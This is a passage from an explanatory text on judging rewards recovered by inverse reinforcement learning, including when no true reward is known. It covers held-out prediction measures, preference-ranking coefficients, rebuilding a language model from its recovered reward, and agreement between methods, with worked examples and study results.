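
Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested whether the distances could tell agents apart, a test that does not require the true reward. They created agents with different policies, recorded several batches of behaviour from each, and recovered a reward from every batch. For each reward in a test set, they found the closest rewards whose agents were known and guessed the most common agent among them. The table shows how often the guess was right for rewards recovered with the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues.

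| Task | Pearson only | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 82.3% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| Bouncing balls | 41.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 56.3% |
| Drone combat | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| StarCraft II | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 68.2% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Robot manipulation | 85.9% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| Hospital records | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |

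They repeated this with two other inverse reinforcement learning methods and with rewards from other sources, for 28 combinations of task and reward. SRRD was significantly more accurate than the plain Pearson distance in all 28, than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. Its lead was clearest on the handwritten rewards, some of which had shaping added by the researchers. On recovered rewards, the plain Pearson distance was often only a few points behind, so the choice of canonical form made a modest difference there.

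High accuracy in this test means that rewards recovered from the same agent resemble one another more than they resemble other agents' rewards, not that they are correct. A method that returned C every time it watched a robot pursuing A, and something quite different for every other robot, would identify the first robot perfectly.

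## Judging a recovered reward when the true one is unknown

Normalised returns and distances such as EPIC require a true reward for comparison. When the demonstrator is a mouse, a driver or somebody else's language model, nobody can supply one. The evaluator must then rely on further records of the demonstrator's behaviour, people who can judge behaviour, and the results of other methods.

### Comparing behaviour with behaviour

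Evaluators usually set some demonstrations aside before fitting the reward, compute the policy π that the reward leads to, and compare π with the held-out demonstrations. Suppose there are N held-out steps, and step i records action aᵢ in state sᵢ.

Action agreement is the share of steps on which the policy's likeliest action is the one the demonstrator took:

(1/N) Σ 1[aᵢ = argmaxₐ π(a|sᵢ)]

The bracket counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. This measure ignores how confident the policy was.

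Held-out log-likelihood takes confidence into account:

(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

A higher log-likelihood is better, but many papers report the negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. If the policy gives almost no probability to an action the demonstrator took, that one step can dominate the average.

Policy divergence compares the two policies' probabilities directly. The most common version is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

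Σ D(s) Σ q(a|s) log [q(a|s) / π(a|s)]

Here q is the demonstrator's policy, D(s) is the share of time the demonstrator spends in state s, and the sums run over states and actions. The result is zero if the policies match in every state the demonstrator visits. An evaluator can often read q directly from a language model but has to estimate it for a person.

Visitation matching runs the policy and checks where it goes. If d(s) is the policy's own share of time in state s, the mismatch is

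½ Σ |D(s) − d(s)|

A related measure compares feature totals, ‖F(demonstrator) − F(policy)‖, where F is the expected discounted sum of each feature. Evaluators can compute it without knowing the true reward. If that reward is a weighted sum of the features, the difference in return between the demonstrator and the policy is the same weighted sum of the gaps in F, so small gaps guarantee a small loss unless the weights are large. The guarantee fails if the demonstrator cares about something the features don't capture.

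Suppose the two-room robot pursues A with σ = 1, and the evaluator has plenty of held-out data. The table lists scores for the soft-optimal policies for four rewards and for a copy that only records how often the robot chose each action in each room.

| Candidate | Action agreement | Log-likelihood | KL divergence | Time in R (robot: 73%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | −0.58 | 0 | 73% |
| B | 73% | −0.58 | 0 | 73% |
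| C | 73% | −1.27 | 0.68 | 99% |
| Zero everywhere | 50% | −0.69 | 0.11 | 50% |
| Copied frequencies, no reward | 73% | −0.58 | 0 | 73% |

Action agreement can't distinguish C from A, because both make the right room the more likely choice. The other measures can, but C scores worse on them than a reward of zero everywhere, even though C has the same optimal policy as A. C's policy almost never leaves R, so it fits badly whenever the robot leaves. None of the measures distinguishes B from A, which is correct if the reward will be used only in this environment. None of them distinguishes A from the copy either, even though the copy contains no reward.

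A robot can also happen to match the demonstrator's state visitation while behaving differently. A robot that leaves R 10% of the time and L 27% of the time spends 73% of its time in R, as the demonstrator does, but it changes rooms on only 15% of steps, compared with 39% for the demonstrator. Counting visits to each state-action pair would reveal the difference.

### Held-out prediction for pedestrians and drivers

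*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used several of these measures on people playing two simulated road games. In one, 52 participants crossed a road on foot within 30 seconds. In the other, 47 participants drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every car. Before any evaluation, the researchers held out 8 of the 40 street layouts and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios, chosen to cover a range of difficulty.

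Their method adapts Fu and colleagues' adversarial method to allow for limited foresight. It trains several policies that share one reward but plan different numbers of steps ahead, then learns how to mix them in each situation. The table compares it with the original method, behaviour cloning and a rule based on the time left before a collision. Each cell gives the pedestrian result first and the highway result second. The last column is the average gap between the model's success rate and each participant's, in percentage points.

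| Model | Learns a reward | Action agreement | Negative log-likelihood | KL divergence | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | 68.9% / 79.4% | 0.95 / 0.62 | 0.037 / 0.0065 | 19.0 / 14.1 |
| Collision rule | No | 48.5% / 79.4% | 1.17 / 0.67 | 0.016 / 0.006 | 51.4 / 14.6 |
| Original adversarial method | Yes | 54.9% / 62.9% | 15.67 / 4.42 | 0.229 / 0.102 | 28.0 / 12.3 |
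| Method with limited foresight | Yes | 64.7% / 71.8% | 1.58 / 1.51 | 0.083 / 0.046 | 17.8 / 11.9 |

The new method beat the original on every measure, but cloning predicted individual actions better than either. This is unsurprising, because cloning in Sun and van der Schaar's formulation is trained directly on log-likelihood.

Each game has five actions, so guessing uniformly would score a negative log-likelihood of 1.61. The original method did far worse than that in both games, and the new one only slightly better, although both matched many more than a fifth of the participants' actions. Both methods must sometimes have assigned almost no probability to the action a participant took.

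The KL column is a weaker test than the formula above because it compares only how often each action occurs overall, so a model can score well while taking actions in the wrong situations. The collision rule has the lowest divergence in both games, yet in the pedestrian game it matched fewer than half of the actions, and its success rate was 51 points away from the typical participant's.

Learning a reward helped most with outcomes. On the highway, the new method's gap was 11.9 points, compared with 14.1 for cloning, and the ranges across training runs did not overlap. For pedestrians, the difference was small and the ranges overlapped.

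The recovered reward also differed from a copy of the policy in a sensible way. It favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten kinds of traffic situation, while participants stood still more often in six of them. This fits someone who wants to cross but waits for cars, though it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Recovering a reward can be useful even if cloning predicts behaviour better. Rawat and Rust point out that a model of behaviour alone can predict the effects of a policy change only if similar changes occurred in the past, and that it can't show whether people would be better off. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* likewise warns against using cloning for welfare analysis. It adds that the raw numbers from a neural reward are not economic utilities either, so researchers should report which differences between rewards the data determine.

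### Good predictions from a misleading reward

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) compares recommended routes with those taken on trips held out by date. It reports how often the two routes matched exactly and how much they overlapped, measured as the number of road segments in both routes divided by the number in at least one. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% with a hand-tuned baseline to 49.6% with inverse reinforcement learning.

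Likelihood ranked the rewards very differently from exact matches. In tests on nine cities, a neural-network reward had a negative log-likelihood (lower is better) of 3.6 per driving route, while a reward with a separate value for every road segment had 26.7. Yet the road-segment reward matched more routes exactly, 49.3% compared with 46.3%. Exact matches are the better measure here because a map service needs the best route rather than a realistic spread of routes. Someone simulating traffic might reasonably prefer likelihood.

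In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers kept using the road, so the method learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This reward improves predictions by compensating for the map error, but it doesn't show that drivers prefer the gate. If the map were corrected, the same reward could send too many drivers that way.

The Google method updates the reward according to the gap between the road segments drivers used and those its policy used. A close match on the training trips therefore shows mainly that training worked, so only held-out trips are useful for evaluation. Even those are a limited test, because they come from the same roads in the same two weeks.

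Adding more rewards can also improve prediction without improving the explanation. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) assume that a demonstrator switches between several goals, each with its own reward. They repeatedly fitted their model to four fifths of the recordings of ten thirsty mice exploring a maze in the dark, and scored it on the rest. With three rewards, the held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier method. The rewards corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring.

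On recordings of people operating a robot arm, the log-likelihood kept rising from −1.81 with two rewards to −0.82 with six. But beyond four, the extra rewards corresponded to brief adjustments of the gripper rather than any recognisable goal. A variant with a similar likelihood had rewards that were harder to interpret. The scores may also be inflated, because the network that assigns a goal to each step takes the current action as an input. If the test uses those assignments, the model is predicting each action partly from information about that same action.

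*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tested the link between prediction and explanation with simulated players whose decision rules were known. The players chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payoffs. In one setting, they responded only to payoffs, apart from some random choices. A language model fine-tuned on their choices had a negative log-likelihood of 0.39, compared with 1.39 for guessing. A version that was never given the payoffs still scored 0.48, because past choices reveal a lot about past payoffs.

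Xie then replaced each player's payoff history with another player's and measured how much less likely the recorded choices became. The negative log-likelihood rose by 2.07 under the players' true rule but by only 0.19 under the language model. A simple reinforcement learning model predicted the original choices less well (0.56), but its probabilities changed more like the true rule's. In a second task, where players searched a grid for high payoffs, the language model did better than the reinforcement learning model on both measures. These models don't use inverse reinforcement learning, but the results are a good reason to test predictions under changed rewards separately from held-out prediction.

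### Asking people to rank behaviour

People who can't write down a reward may still be able to say which of two behaviours they prefer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several recordings, or mixtures of recordings with given probabilities. The evaluator then ranks the same items by their expected return under the reward, and measures how well the rankings agree with Kendall's tau-b:

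(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In their example, a self-driving car can complete its trip (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A fourth option completes the trip 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This gamble therefore ranks above staying parked under the reward. A sensible person would rank it below, but would order the other five pairs the same way. The coefficient is (5 − 1)/√(6 × 6) = 0.67.

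For the two-room robot, suppose someone whose preferences match A ranks three recordings that start in L. The robot settles in R in the first, moves at every step in the second and never leaves L in the third. The returns under A are 10, 5.26 and 0. B gives the same returns, so its coefficient is 1. Under C the returns are 10, −18.4 and 0. This reverses the order of the last two recordings, one of the three pairs, so C's coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. But if none of the recordings showed the robot leaving R, C would get a perfect score. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking behaviours that differ a lot from one another.

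They prove that shaping is guaranteed to leave the coefficient unchanged if and only if the two behaviours in every compared pair start from the same distribution of states. Suppose we compare a robot that starts in R and stays there with one that starts in L and moves at every step. The returns are 10 and 5.26 under A but 0 and 5.26 under B, so A and B rank the pair in opposite orders even though they are equivalent. The theorem also assumes that behaviour continues forever. If a recording stops after ten steps, the discounted potential of the final state remains in the return, and for B this can be as large as 3.5.

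To test whether the coefficient helps in practice, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. In the task, a small grid world, an agent has to find food and water and spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 recordings and then repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that led to better policies 65% of the time when they had only the reward functions, 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well. They also found the choice less mentally demanding with this extra information.

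The gain is large, but the researchers generated the ranking from the task's own measure of success instead of asking a human expert, so the coefficient already contained information about which reward would do better. The experiment shows that people can make good use of an accurate ranking, but it did not test whether real experts rank behaviour accurately enough. The rewards were also handwritten, so the study provides no direct evidence about rewards recovered from demonstrations.

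### Rebuilding a language model's behaviour

A language model can answer the same prompt thousands of times, so an evaluator can test a recovered reward by trying to rebuild the model from it. Beigi and colleagues do this in IR³. They assume that developers tuned the model to maximise a reward while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. The reward for answer y to prompt x is then

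R(x, y) = β log [tuned(y|x) / original(y|x)] + c(x)

where "tuned" and "original" are the probabilities of the answer after and before tuning, and β is the strength of the penalty. The reward is high for answers that tuning made more likely. The term c(x) can be any number for each prompt, so behaviour reveals how answers to the same prompt compare but not how answers to different prompts do.

To estimate R, IR³ trains a network to score one answer from the tuned model above four from the original. The researchers then train the original model on the recovered reward, using the same settings as the first tuning. They did this for five known reward models, using Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but it was the highest of the five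 results. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the retrained model's answer to the tuned model's between 46% and 49% of the time.

They also compared this procedure with two ways of copying the tuned model without a separate reward. Imitation trains the original model on the tuned model's answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, one from each model, treating the tuned model's answer as the better one.

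| Model | KL divergence from tuned model | Known reward | Win rate against tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on IR³'s reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

Tuning raised the known reward by 2.40. Retraining on the recovered reward reproduced 94% of that gain, compared with 68% for imitation. The recovered reward therefore contains most of the information needed to reproduce the tuned behaviour. But DPO reproduced 99% without recovering a separate reward, so reproducing the behaviour doesn't show that the recovered reward is right. Beigi and colleagues accept that many rewards could lead to the same policy. Unlike DPO, their method is meant to produce a reward that fits the change in behaviour and that they can break into interpretable parts, such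 as a preference for long answers.

The divergences are hard to interpret on their own. The original model was only 0.046 away from the tuned one before any copying, so a value of 0.024 is not as small as it looks. Imitation closed two thirds of the gap in reward but hardly reduced the divergence. A win rate near 50% also has limits, because it means the judge finds the two models' answers about equally good, and those answers can still be quite different.

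An auditor who doesn't know the original reward could still compute the win rate and, with access to both models' probabilities, the divergence. The auditor would also need the model from before tuning, which companies don't always release. A harder test would use the recovered reward to train a different model, or to train on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, because methods that only copy behaviour are less useful in those cases.

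### When several methods agree

An evaluator can also run several methods on the same demonstrations and trust the features of the reward on which they agree. The methods usually share data and assumptions, so they can make the same mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

Kim and colleagues compared the rewards from their method with those from the original adversarial method and found an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the same method had correlations of 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers, so changing the method made little more difference than repeating the training.

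Shaping can change these correlations because they are computed on raw rewards. Over the two-room robot's four possible steps, A has a raw correlation of 0.71 with B, an equivalent reward, and 0.70 with C, which is not equivalent. A raw correlation of 0.75 could therefore come from rewards that agree perfectly or differ seriously. With EPIC's canonical forms, the correlations become 1 with B and 0.45 with C. An evaluator should convert rewards to these forms before correlating them, or use SRRD if the sample is missing many transitions.

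Two methods can agree perfectly and both be wrong. In the earlier example, the robot pursues A but is careless in L and careful in R. Any two methods that assume equal care in both rooms and use the same anchor normalisation will return the same reward with enough data, and that reward will include a penalty for leaving R that is absent from the true reward. Kim and colleagues' two methods make different assumptions about how far ahead people plan, so their agreement suggests that this assumption has a limited effect on the reward. Their agreement is not evidence for the assumptions they share, such as the way both derive a reward from a discriminator.

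Studies of mice show that methods can share more than a model of choice. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) compares reward maps from several methods with one another, a random map and a handmade "perfect" map that puts the reward for thirsty mice at the water port. One method, IQ-Learn, used an earlier study's division of the recordings into seeking water, going home and exploring. If its map also shows a reward at the water port, this is partly because someone had already labelled those stretches as seeking water. Agreement with the handmade map mainly shows that the result fits what researchers expected. Sheng and colleagues found the same three goals as earlier work, but they had set the number of rewards to three partly to make that comparison possible.

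Evidence other than the recorded behaviour provides a more independent test of a recovered reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards inferred from the spontaneous behaviour of mice with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from rewards. Methods that return a single number for each reward produced a moderate correlation, and a method that returns a skewed distribution produced the highest. The correlation is real evidence because the average reward could easily have failed to track dopamine. The match in the shape of the distribution is weaker evidence because the researchers chose a skewed form knowing that dopamine signals are skewed.

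When no outside measurement exists, an evaluator can simulate a demonstrator that pursues the recovered reward, run each method on the simulated record, and check whether the method returns an equivalent reward. Simulating a demonstrator that, like the careless robot, breaks an assumption the methods share will show whether they would all fail together. Xie notes that such a simulation can't establish how a real person makes decisions, but it can expose a faulty inference before anyone applies it to people.
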